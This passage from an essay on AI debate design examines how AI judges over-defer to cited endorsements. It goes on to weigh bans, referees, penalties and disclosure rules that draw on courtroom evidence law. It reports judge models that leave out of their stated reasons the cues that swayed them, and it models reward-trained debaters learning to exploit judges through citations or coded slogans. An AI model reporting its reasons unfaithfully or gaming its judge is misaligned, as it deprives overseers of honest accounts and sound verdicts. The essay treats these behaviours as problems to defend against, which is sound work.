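| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The model's accuracy was therefore more than 70 percentage points higher when the physician was right than when the physician was wrong. The model also became more certain of its answers when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. With the first-year student, the lowest-ranked endorser, the model did worse when the student was right than when the student was wrong. Mammen and colleagues describe the gain from a student's correct endorsement as near zero, but their detailed results show a loss of 12.7 points. An endorsement from a first-year student who does any better than guessing is some evidence for the endorsed answer, so students seem to have had negative excess influence on the model.

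It is less clear whether the model overreacted to physicians. If physicians are right with probability p, and their mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, the model's accuracy with a physician's help is 0.924p + 0.187(1 − p). That is higher than its unaided 54.3% whenever p is above about 0.48. Real physicians are presumably right more often than that on medical exam questions, so this model would gain from deferring to them. The experiment shows how much damage a wrong expert can do, but it doesn't show how often a sensible judge should follow experts.

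Deference is more dangerous in debates because debaters choose whom to cite. If both sides of a question can usually find a physician who supports them, one physician's support is weak evidence. A judge that defers as this model does would still tend to side with whichever debater cited a physician, and a debater trained against that judge would learn to cite one.

The design has two problems. First, it has no control in which the added line is neutral, and for some models any extra line seems to matter. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than with no added line. The pattern across levels of expertise is more trustworthy than the comparison with the bare question, and it holds for this model too, since the gain becomes a 6-point loss when a physician endorses the wrong answer. Second, answers were read directly from the probabilities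 of the answer letters before the models wrote anything, so the results don't show what a reasoning model would do after working through the question.

### Deferring to sources and agreeing with users

Developers already train models to resist sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that this training still leaves models prone to defer to a claimed authority. They asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer freely, then repeated the questions with a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it.

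In most models, the note did more damage than a user who claimed to be an expert and endorsed the same wrong answer. Among the five models whose internal workings could be inspected, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the phrase "verified source" changed the most, so the effect depended on the note's wording and not just its presence.

The trivia results suggest that verifying endorsements, a safeguard that looks harmless, might mislead an AI judge. If a tool marked the College of Doctors' support for the charge as verified, the judge might treat the answer itself as verified. Nobody has tested this in a debate.

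Kumar and Chopra also looked inside the models for the cause of the difference. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a feature of the text. Kumar and Chopra found one direction for endorsements from sources and another for endorsements from users. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. The effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction greatly reduced both kinds of agreement. Even so, a judge model that has passed a sycophancy test could defer to authorities a debater cites, and would need a separate test for that.

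### Steering a judge away from authority

If deference corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, one can subtract that direction while the model is running, a technique called steering that requires no retraining. Mammen and colleagues built their direction from the difference between correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a school pupil, without naming either. Subtracting it made models less likely to follow a physician who endorsed a wrong answer, and their accuracy recovered towards its unaided level. A direction derived only from writing style thus weakened the effect of an explicit title, which suggests that the models represent the two similarly and that a debater could gain some authority by writing like an expert, without citing one.

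Kumar and Chopra derived a direction from prompts with and without a source's endorsement, and removed it from five models. On trivia questions, agreement with wrong sources fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 82.8% to 53.3% in OLMo-2, but only from 58.7% to 55.8% in Gemma-4. They detected no loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests, but the tests were small and could have missed losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. They also cite a study of medical questions by Joswin and colleagues, in which a direction averaged across questions had little effect.

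These results concern wrong endorsements. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the steered models could still benefit from a source that was right, which is the more important gap for a debate judge. Good steering would reduce the College's influence from 1.73 to 0.85 in the example above and no further, but nobody has shown that steering can be tuned that finely. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of closed commercial models lack.

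### Retesting the judges of 2026

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old, so it matters whether newer judges do better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the tests of CALM, an earlier benchmark of bias in AI judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers to a question, before and after the researchers added something irrelevant to the prompt. They tested two language models from 2024, five from 2026, and eight typed decision models, a new kind of system that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. They called a judge biased if the addition changed at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond those that change when one simply sends the same prompt again. (That margin separates bias from noise. It says nothing about how much change was warranted.)

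Claims about majorities have lost much of their force with recent language models. When the prompt stated that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, none of the five language models from 2026 met the threshold for bias, but five of the eight decision models did. Two of those five were built on Qwen3.8-27B. They changed 26 and 27 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B when it judged in the ordinary way. A debate designer therefore can't assume that a language model will keep its resistance to "most residents want this" once it is converted into a decision model. Designers have a strong incentive to convert, since the 2026 language models cost about 37 times as much per verdict.

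Invented citations were still a problem for the newest language models. Lukassen and colleagues added citations to the better answer as well as the worse one, which the original benchmark had not done, and found that both kinds of judge were biased when the better answer had the citation. The decision models, at least, were biased against the cited answer. The typical decision model was 66% accurate without citations, 81% accurate when the worse answer had one and 41% accurate when the better answer had one.

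This is the opposite of deference, and it may not be a mistake. A language model had made up the citations, and some were absurd. One credited Nelson Mandela with a remark on the last step in the growth of a young bird. A judge is sensible to distrust an answer with such a citation. Only a test with genuine citations could show whether these judges also mark down answers that have real support.

The decision models' less confident verdicts were generally easier to reverse. Across most tests, the irrelevant additions reversed 30% of verdicts that the model had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those above 90%. The citations on better answers were an exception, and reversed confident verdicts too. Value-laden questions probably produce many close calls, so even a weak cue could decide them. The additions also often moved a probability by more than ten points without changing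 the verdict, which would matter if training used the judge's probability as the debater's reward.

### When the name doesn't fit the argument

A judge can also respond to the combination of a name and an argument. Loi tested this in a preregistered study, fixing and publishing the design beforehand. He collected 2,976 ratings of six short political arguments from five chat models and one typed decision model, changing only the person or organisation named as the source of each argument. Each rating came from a separate request so that a model could not compare the versions.

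In Loi's leading example, GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about American AI policy, one appealing to national security and the other to civil rights. He attributed each argument to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and to the College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

| Argument | Mean rating as CODEPINK's | Mean rating as the College Republicans' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
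| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The gap of 0.28 on national security vanishes on civil rights. Loi's explanation is that the model marked down an argument that CODEPINK seemed unlikely to make, so the rating reflected doubt about who wrote the argument as well as its strength. A general preference for one group would instead have helped that group by about the same amount on both arguments, and a better argument would have scored higher under both names. Loi also found sizeable effects of this kind in some German and Swiss comparisons, but not for GPT-4o or the decision model.

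The study has no condition without a name, so it cannot show whether the model penalised CODEPINK or gave the College Republicans extra credit, which matters for a debate. If the national-security argument would have scored 0.64 anonymously, the whole gap is a penalty for CODEPINK's name. If it would have scored 0.36, the whole gap is extra credit to the College Republicans for saying what everyone expects of them. The two groups also differ in fame and expertise, not just politics, so the study cannot separate the effects of the three.

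An earlier experiment includes the missing baseline. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model rated each statement once without a source and nine times with different attributions, for 192,000 ratings in total. When no source was given, the models mostly agreed with each other's statements, at around 90% or more. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

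One of their examples is close to Loi's. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed 85% with a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. The label may have been grounds for doubting the attribution, but not for dropping agreement with the statement to zero.

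The baseline shows that the label reduced agreement with these statements, which Loi's design can't show. A nationality label isn't equivalent to an endorsement, since "a person from China" has no record that anyone could check. Still, both experiments suggest that if a debater cites a surprising ally such as the Motorists' Association, an AI judge might trust the argument less, although it should trust it more.

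### What judges leave out of their reasons

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether a judge's explanation of its verdict reveals excess influence. Six language models chose between two answers to a factual question, or between two short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers labelled one text as, for example, the work of an expert and the other as the work of an unknown source, then swapped the labels. They recorded how much the choices changed and how often the reasons mentioned a label.

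In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer carried the "expert" label and 44% of the time when the second answer did, a shift of 18 percentage points. GPT-4o never mentioned the label in its reasons, which cited qualities of the text such as clarity and completeness.

Other labels produced larger effects. When the labels described the writers of two stories as educated and uneducated, Qwen3's choices shifted by 74 points, but only 13% of its reasons mentioned education. Averaged over all labels and models, choices shifted more for stories than for factual answers (about 23 points against 18), but the reasons mentioned the labels less often (2% against 10%). Value-laden questions, like stories, have no answer key, so labels may also shift choices more on these questions and be mentioned less often,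 although nobody has tested this.

Explanations can also overstate a label's influence. On factual questions, the writer's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons, yet swapping the ethnic labels barely changed its choices. An auditor who searched the reasons for references to labels would have flagged ethnicity and missed most of the expert effect.

The models in this experiment are no longer current, and the prompt asked for only a brief reason, which left little room for a full account. Newer judges sometimes mention a cue in order to reject it. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted the claim that 90% of people preferred the other answer, wrote that popularity does not measure accuracy, and chose the better answer. That is encouraging, but dismissing a cue in writing is no more reliable than not mentioning it as evidence of what caused the verdict, since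 judges can deny an influence that affected them, as Cohen's students did with their party.

To find out whether the College of Doctors' endorsement decided a debate, an auditor has to run the judge twice more, once without the endorsement and once with it given to the other side, and edit the opponent's replies to match each time.

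## Banning endorsement citations

A ban is meant to make such audits unnecessary by deterring debaters from citing endorsements. Its success depends on how well a referee can tell an endorsement from an ordinary fact, and on what happens when the referee catches one too late.

### A ban for the car-charge debate

For the debate about charging drivers, a workable ban could read:

> 1. A debater may not state or imply that a person or body supports or opposes an answer to the question.
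> 2. A debater may use facts, data and forecasts from any source, and may name the source.
> 3. A debater may mention an endorsement if the answer depends on whether that endorsement exists, but must first tell the referee what the endorsement is meant to prove.

The first clause rules out "The College of Doctors supports the charge". The second lets the debater keep the College's asthma figures.

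The referee, a person or AI model other than the judge, reads every turn as it arrives. The opponent can also report a suspected breach, but only to the referee, not to the judge. In court, lawyers usually object in front of the jury. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, a paper on courtroom objections, warns that jurors may then think the testimony is more important because it worries the lawyer.

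The referee strikes any sentence that breaches the ban, deducts a fixed amount from the debater's reward if the breach is clear, and declares the debate forfeited if the debater does it again. The judge has already read the sentence by then, so striking it only means telling the judge to ignore it.

A rule this short will need examples. A guide for lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine sorts statements into those that are allowed, those that are not, and some that are "problematic" for a prosecutor. The list of things a prosecutor may not do runs from page 4 to page 18. A referee's list would probably also grow long.

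### Three borderline sentences

The second clause allows "The College of Doctors recorded 300 asthma admissions in the city centre last year" because it gives a checkable number and its source, even though some judges will take it as a sign of the College's support. The debater could move the College's name to a note, but it should stay in the sentence because a judge who can't repeat the count needs to know who did it.

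"The College of Doctors has concluded that the charge would make the city's children healthier" is harder to rule on, because it is partly a forecast and partly approval. A referee could ask whether the opponent can dispute anything in the sentence besides the College's authority. If the College has published an estimate, the debater should cite it. If it hasn't, the referee should strike the sentence, even though the judge then loses the doctors' considered view on asthma.

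The third clause allows this argument: "The Civic Party supports the charge and holds 24 of the council's 40 seats, so the charge will survive next year's vote." Here the party's position is the fact in dispute. If the cameras take five years to pay for themselves, a charge that the council repeals after one year would waste money, so whether the charge can keep enough support to last is part of the question.

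Courts have long made exceptions of this kind. Under the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the official text of the rules for US federal courts, a lawyer may not use a person's liability insurance to prove that the person was careless, but may use it to prove who owned the car. A lawyer also may not use a company's safety improvements after an accident to prove negligence, but may use them to prove, "if disputed", that a precaution was feasible. The words "if disputed" are worth copying, because without them a debater could bring up the charge's political survival in every debate just to name the Civic Party. The third clause's notice requirement also has a precedent, because prosecutors who want to use a defendant's other crimes for a permitted purpose must explain that purpose in writing before the trial.

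The exception still weakens the ban. The judge now knows the Civic Party's position and has to use it to predict the council's vote but ignore it when deciding whether the charge is a good idea.

### Exclusion in court

Courts also have an alternative to a blanket ban. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of other harms such as confusion and delay, substantially outweighs its probative value (how much it helps to prove something). The advisory committee's note, printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 403* (2013), defines unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. In debate design, probative value and unfair prejudice roughly correspond to evidential weight and excess influence.

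A referee with this power would rule on each endorsement separately. In the earlier invented example, the doctors' endorsement moved verdicts by 15 percentage points, of which five were warranted and ten were not. It is debatable whether ten "substantially" outweighs five. If 12 of the 15 points had been warranted, the referee clearly should admit the endorsement. The word "substantially" favours admission in doubtful cases, whereas a ban excludes even endorsements that would easily pass.

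The same advisory note describes the more specific exclusions that follow Rule 403 as applications of that rule's policy to particular situations. A ban on endorsements would be another such exclusion, and it makes sense if most endorsements would fail the Rule 403 test. That is more plausible for endorsements from political parties than for those from doctors on asthma. Under the note, courts should also consider whether a litigant has other means of proof. This supports a ban, since a debater can often present the data behind the doctors' view.

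The closest thing to a ban on endorsements is the rule against vouching. A prosecutor may argue that a witness is credible because the evidence fits, but may not personally assure jurors that the witness is truthful. *Conriquez v. Paramo* (2012), a federal court decision from California, gives two reasons, both taken from the Supreme Court. Jurors may infer that the prosecutor has seen evidence they haven't, and they may trust the government's judgement instead of making their own. Both reasons apply to an endorsement from the College of Doctors. The judge may infer from a bare endorsement that the College has reasons nobody has presented, and may defer to its prestige instead of looking for them.

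The Supreme Court case, *United States v. Young* (1985), also shows how one breach can lead to another. The defence lawyer told the jury that the prosecutor didn't believe in his own case. Nobody objected, and the prosecutor replied with his own opinion of the evidence. If one debater cites the doctors and the referee misses it, the other is similarly tempted to cite the motorists.

### Making a breach unprofitable

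A debater trained on reward should learn to comply if

p × F > G,

where p is the probability that the referee detects a breach, F is the penalty, and G is the expected gain from the cue. All amounts are shares of what a win is worth. The debater doesn't have to calculate anything, because training makes the kinds of turn that earn more reward more common.

In the example, citing the doctors raises the chance of winning from 50% to 65%, so G is 0.15. If the referee catches 60% of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 0.25, or a quarter of a win.

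Striking the sentence does not penalize the debater. Even if the judge could forget it completely, a debater who is caught would return to a 50% chance of winning and lose only the words used on it, while one who isn't caught would have a 65% chance. If the judge can't forget the sentence, the debater gains whether caught or not.

Forfeiting the debate is a much harsher penalty. A debater who is caught loses its 65% chance of winning, so catching more than 23% of breaches is enough to deter it. But a debater that is already losing has less to forfeit. If the endorsement has the same effect in log-odds, it raises a 10% chance of winning to about 17%, and the referee must catch about 42% of breaches to deter it. A fixed deduction doesn't have this weakness, which is a good reason to use one even when forfeiture is available.

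### The debater who broke no rule

On this arithmetic, a designer can make up for a poor referee by raising the penalty, but referees also punish debaters who have done nothing wrong. If the referee wrongly flags a legitimate sentence with probability f, and the penalty is F, the debater should include that sentence only if it adds more than f × F to its chance of winning. If f is 10% and forfeiting a debate lowers the chance of winning by about 50 percentage points, the debater should leave out any fact that adds less than about five points. Debaters could easily omit the asthma figures for this reason, although the ban expressly allows them.

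False alarms may also be common even with a fairly accurate referee. Suppose that of 1,000 sentences naming an organisation, 100 appeal to its endorsement and 900 cite a fact. A referee who catches 90% of the appeals and wrongly flags 10% of the factual citations will penalise 90 of each. A stricter referee would catch more appeals, but would probably flag more factual citations too.

Grant writes in *Mirroring the Trial*, a study of closing arguments, that courts have found the bar on vouching and the related bar on personal opinions very hard to apply coherently. Some jurisdictions have prohibited argument about whether witnesses are credible, which is often the purpose of a closing argument. Trehan (2014), in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes how the vouching doctrine expanded. It began by stopping prosecutors from claiming that they could verify a witness's honesty. In some circumstances,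 it now also prevents witnesses who cooperate with the government from telling the jury that they have promised to be truthful. About 12% of defendants sentenced in federal courts in 2012 had cooperated, so the extension affects many cases.

A debate designer can limit the damage by reserving deductions for clear breaches and letting debaters rewrite doubtful sentences after a warning. Debaters would then have little reason to drop useful facts, but also little reason to avoid sentences that might break the ban.

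### Cues that name nobody

Leakage is harder to stop than open citation. A slogan can remind the judge of the campaign that uses it. If voters associate one party with liberty and the other with public health, describing the charge mainly in terms of either concern can suggest which party is speaking. A word that one camp prefers and the other avoids can have the same effect. None of these names an endorser, but the first clause of the ban forbids implying support as well as stating it.

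Word lists can't enforce that clause. A program that searches for "supports" would flag "The traffic study supports the forecast" and miss the earlier hint, "those who treat the city's asthmatic children". Adding phrases to the list doesn't help much, because the same phrase can be a cue in one debate and a plain description in another. If the Motorists' Association has put "a tax on getting to work" on its posters for years, a local judge may read the phrase as the Association's opinion, while a judge from another city would read it as a complaint about cost.

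The referee therefore has to decide what this judge is likely to infer from the phrase beyond its claim about the charge. A language model can attempt that, but it needs information about the city's politics at least as good as the judge's, and that information will go out of date as slogans change. Even a referee who understood every association would face a hard choice, because if the ban covers every phrase linked to a party, the debater can't use ordinary language to make the argument of people who worry about liberty.

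Penalties on open citation can also push debaters towards coded cues. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and the referee catches 90% of named endorsements. Naming the doctors then carries an expected penalty of 0.18, which exceeds the gain of 0.15, so debaters stop doing it. A slogan that hints at an endorser might gain only 0.08, but if the referee catches one slogan in ten, its expected penalty is 0.02. Training would then favour slogans. Deterring them would take a penalty above 0.8, and if the referee also wrongly flagged a tenth of ordinary phrases, each ordinary phrase would carry an expected penalty of more than 0.08.

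This substitution still has some value because, in the example, it reduces the cue's influence from 15 points to eight. But the remaining cue is harder for the opponent to answer, because until somebody mentions the Civic Party, the opponent cannot reply that the party supports every road charge.

A judge who follows local politics will also know where the parties stand before the debate begins, and no rule about what debaters write can remove that knowledge.

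### Telling people to disregard what they have heard

Once a banned citation has reached the judge, the ban depends on instructing the judge to ignore it. Courts constantly give juries such instructions. The legal scholar David Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, called it well known that the legal system depends on them and that they don't work.

The largest body of evidence comes from mock jurors, people who read or watch a trial for an experiment and give a verdict. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the expected direction, and a small but robust effect remained when jurors were instructed to disregard it. It is therefore too strong to say that such instructions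 never help, but a small remaining effect can still decide a close debate.

When a referee allows a challenged sentence, the judge may give it more weight than if nobody had challenged it. Steblay and colleagues found that evidence gained influence when one side contested it and the court then admitted it. This is another reason to keep the judge out of arguments about breaches.

Giving jurors a reason to ignore evidence can help. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* reports that, in the meta-analysis, instructions to ignore evidence against the defendant worked less well when the court gave no reason or said that someone had obtained the evidence illegally. In one of the individual experiments, mock jurors ignored evidence if the court called it unreliable, but used the same evidence if the court excluded it to protect the defendant's rights.

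That makes the doctors' endorsement awkward to strike. A referee can honestly tell the judge to ignore the Civic Party's endorsement if the party supports every road charge. But the College of Doctors may be reliable on asthma, so the honest reason to ignore its endorsement is that the rules forbid citing it. Mock jurors seem least willing to disregard evidence for that kind of reason.

Professional judges might do better, since they have legal training and regularly exclude evidence. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this with 265 sitting American judges at five training conferences. Each judge decided several short written cases. For each case, some judges read only the admissible facts, and others also read something they were supposed to ignore. For the disputed search, the study measured whether judges admitted what the police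 had found, so the last column of the table includes every judge who knew what that was. In the other cases where judges had to rule on the information, the column includes only those who excluded it.

| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
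| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his own lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in an assault case | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
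| Drugs and a gun found in a disputed search | Found that police had grounds to search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The effect of the old fraud convictions was only marginally significant, and the last two differences were not significant. The others were, and some were very large. Excluding the information also seems to have made little difference once the judges knew it. Among those who admitted the conversation between the plaintiff and his lawyer, 25% found for the plaintiff, compared with 29.2% of those who excluded it. (These groups were small, and the judges sorted themselves into them by their own rulings.)

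One objection is that the judges could have ignored the information but chose to use it because they thought justice required it. Wistrich and colleagues find this implausible for the settlement demands. It is hard to see what idea of justice would lead a judge to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. In a debate, it matters less whether judges are unable or unwilling to ignore the information, since it affects the verdict either way.

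The two cases in which judges seemed to succeed are encouraging, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the search case, the experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points but only about a 21% chance of detecting a difference of ten. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have been more careful because a higher court was likely to review those decisions, but they say more data would be needed to know. If they are right, judges in a debate might also be better at ignoring struck sentences when they expect an audit.

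None of this evidence comes from AI debate, and most of the information in these experiments was more striking than a doctors' endorsement. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people ignore information more easily when they don't need it for a sound decision, when it isn't vivid or emotional, when they aren't doing other demanding mental work, and above all when something has cast doubt on it. A dull endorsement in a one-sided debate might therefore be fairly easy to ignore, but an endorsement from the judge's own party in a close debate about values would be much harder. Some mock jurors even overcorrect, and treat the side that introduced the evidence worse than if they had never heard it.

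A police officer's opinion is perhaps closer to an endorsement than anything in the table. Temple Law School describes a case in which jurors could hear a detective tell a suspect, in a recorded interrogation, that the police were confident they had the right person. The available remedy was to instruct jurors to treat the detective's words only as background to the suspect's answers. A brief in the case urged the court to cut the words from the recording, on the grounds that such an instruction could not work.

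### After a breach reaches the judge

A penalty imposed after the judge has read a forbidden citation can still discourage debaters from breaking the rule in later debates, but it can't correct the verdict in the current one. During training, occasional bad verdicts may be tolerable if breaches become rare enough.

A forfeit is a poor penalty when a city will act on the verdict, because the council would reject the car charge over a debater's mention of the doctors, regardless of the charge's merits. The designer should therefore penalize the debater by reducing its reward and settle the car-charge question separately. If the debater is no longer in training, though, reducing its reward has no effect, and compliance depends on habits it has already learned.

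After a debater breaks the ban, a judge who hasn't read the offending sentence has to settle the question. Wistrich and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for courts, with one judge handling settlement talks and disputes about evidence and another deciding the case. Replacing a human judge in the middle of a debate is expensive. With an AI judge, the referee can delete the sentence, along with any replies that repeat it, and give the edited debate to a fresh copy of the model. This is safer than asking the first copy to disregard the endorsement and trusting its claim that it did, because AI judges often don't mention the cues that influenced them when they explain their decisions. The fresh copy will still read any slogans the referee missed.

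## Requiring disclosure of all relevant endorsers

Under a disclosure rule, a debater may cite the College of Doctors, but the judge must also learn who else has taken a position and the basis for each endorsement. The rule is mainly meant to counter selective citation, since a debater that can choose among dozens of bodies will name the one most likely to impress the judge. Disclosure adds the names the debater left out, rather than removing the one it chose, as a ban would.

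### From one citation to a full table

Suppose the debater arguing for the car charge writes "The College of Doctors supports the charge". The sentence goes first to a clerk, a person or AI model other than the judge. The clerk holds it back until the judge can read it with its context, because a judge who read it alone would form an impression before seeing the context.

Each debater then sends the clerk a list of every relevant endorser it knows of, including those that hurt its own case. They send their lists simultaneously, because otherwise the debater that went second could safely omit any damaging endorser that the first had missed.

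Each entry needs a link to a public statement, with notes on the date and on the endorser's exact position, stake in the outcome and links to other endorsers. The clerk opens every statement, rejects entries it can't confirm, merges the two lists and settles the wording of the notes. The judge then sees the sentence about the doctors with the finished table beside it, and the debate resumes. The table doesn't count towards either side's word limit. Nobody can prove what a debater knew, so the penalty for omissions should depend on whether a standard search would have found the missing endorser.

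For the car charge, the table might look like this:

| Endorser | Exact position | Date | Stake | Links to other endorsers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College of Doctors | Supports a charge to reduce exhaust; takes no view on the price | March 2026 | Members who drive to the central hospital would pay | None found |
| Civic Party | Supports the charge as proposed | January 2026 | Proposed the charge; holds 24 of 40 council seats | None found |
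| Motorists' Association | Opposes the charge, as it has every earlier road charge | February 2026 | Members would pay | Paid for the survey that the Retailers' Federation cites |
| Retailers' Federation | Opposes the charge unless it ends at 6 p.m. | May 2026 | Members fear losing customers | Relies on the Motorists' Association's survey |

The doctors' support now looks weaker because they haven't endorsed this price, but also stronger because some of them would have to pay it. The retailers turn out to want a different charge and may not oppose charges altogether. The debater's sentence included none of this, and an opponent with few words left might not have mentioned it.

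### Three names or one

The links column matters most when several endorsers agree. Suppose the Nurses' Guild and the Parents' Forum also support the charge, and each of the three bodies is right 70% of the time. One such endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3. If the three reached their views independently, an undecided judge can multiply the ratios:

(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, which gives 12.7/13.7, or about 93% confidence.

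If the Guild and the Forum repeat whatever the College decides, they would have supported the charge once the College did, whether or not it was a good idea. Their endorsements each have a ratio of one, and the judge should stop at 70%. A note such as "adopts the College's statement in full" in the links column lets the judge see this. The date column can only rule out copying, by showing that a body spoke before the College.

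A judge who has no such note and thinks copying as likely as not should be about 76% confident in the charge. Copiers always agree, whereas three independent bodies agree only 37% of the time, so unanimous support raises the probability of copying from 50% to 73%. A judge who settled halfway between the two figures, at about 81%, would be too confident because that estimate ignores this evidence of copying.

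Connected endorsers are common. Outside groups often file amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs, which argue for a particular ruling. Mother Jones' *Billionaires know just how they want Supreme Court justices to rule* (2026) traced $1.3 billion from a small number of conservative billionaires and funding networks to 111 groups. Those groups filed 626 amicus briefs in 25 major US Supreme Court cases. The data came from True North Research, a progressive watchdog, and much of the money may have paid for work other than the briefs.

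A judge would be wrong to count 111 groups with a few shared funders as 111 independent voices, but could also be wrong to count them as one, because donors often give to groups that already agree with them. A note about a shared funder shows the judge that two endorsements may be connected, but not how much to discount the second.

### What silence should tell a judge

If a debater names only the College, a suspicious judge could assume that the other endorsers would hurt the debater's case. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that such suspicion can force disclosure without any rule requiring it. Their argument, known as unraveling, concerns sellers who can prove the quality of their goods or say nothing, but can't lie.

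Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one.

If every sender stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to report. The silent senders would then have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a sender with a 3 would report too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a sender with a 2 would also report. Only senders with a 1 would stay silent, and the receiver would therefore take silence to mean a 1.

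These steps assume that the receiver knows the sender has the number and wants a high guess, that reporting is free, and that lying is impossible. They also assume that the receiver follows the reasoning to the end, which many participants did not do. Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender reported nothing. Senders' expectations of these guesses were accurate on average, so withholding low numbers was sensible.

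Receivers did better when they got repeated feedback. A judge of value-laden questions gets little feedback, because no answer key exists. A designer could give an AI judge some by revealing after each training debate which endorsers the debaters had left out, though nobody appears to have tried this. Silence is also harder to interpret in a debate than in the game, because a debater may not know of any other endorsers or may have reached its word limit.

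### Does an opponent make disclosure unnecessary?

The receiver in that game hears from only one side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts studied parties with opposed interests who compete to inform a decision-maker. They found that even a decision-maker who draws no conclusions from silence can reach the decision that full information would support, because whenever the decision-maker is about to make a mistake, some party would gain from correcting it and can prove the relevant fact.

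Debate fits the assumption about interests almost perfectly, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If the debater for the charge names the College but omits the retailers, the opponent has a strong incentive to mention them, so compulsory lists of endorsers seem to add nothing.

Disclosure requirements help where the other assumptions fail. The result requires that somebody who would benefit from a fact knows it and can reveal it without giving up much. An opponent may not have found the retailers' statement, and under a word limit, a sentence about them displaces an argument about traffic. The clerk's search helps opponents learn about such statements, and a table outside the word limit lets them include the information without cutting arguments. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving debaters extra space for this information, and a designer could offer that space without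 penalising omissions.

The remaining assumption is harder to meet. Milgrom and Roberts allow the decision-maker to be naive about what the parties are hiding, but require it to draw the right conclusion once all the facts are out. The AI models that accepted wrong exam answers from a "board-certified physician" would not have met that condition, and a judge like them could still give the College too much weight after reading a complete table. Disclosure therefore protects better against selective citation than against excessive deference to one prestigious name.

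### Who belongs on the list

Two debaters can argue indefinitely about which endorsers are relevant. California has avoided much of this argument by using criteria that an official can check. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1416* (2022) added supporters and opponents to the ballot label, the short description of a state measure that voters see when they vote.

Supporters worried about one side outspending the other. A campaign sheet from AAUW (2021), a women's organisation, cited Proposition 22, the 2020 measure that let companies such as Uber treat drivers as contractors. Its backers spent $205 million, over ten times as much as its opponents. With the lists, voters would have seen that the ACLU of Southern California and the state's firefighters opposed it. This argument applies less to AI debate because both sides get the same number of words.

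Under the California Elections Code's *Section 9051* (2023), each side's list of endorsers may run to 125 characters, including spaces, and may not include political parties. To be listed, a nonprofit must have existed for at least four years and have had either a full-time employee or more than 500 donors in that time. It can't have been created as a campaign committee. A representative must sign a statement of the group's position under penalty of perjury, and the Secretary of State checks the paperwork.

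None of these criteria concerns whether the endorser knows anything about the measure. That makes them easy to enforce, since a clerk can look up a founding date much more reliably than judge expertise, but it leaves voters to work out why an endorser matters. *General Election* (Johnson, 2026) gave county officials the labels for the 14 propositions on the 3 November 2026 ballot. The labels list the California Professional Firefighters as supporters of a larger state reserve fund and of limits on new property taxes. The firefighters may have good reasons, since state money helps pay for public safety, but the label has no room to explain their stake.

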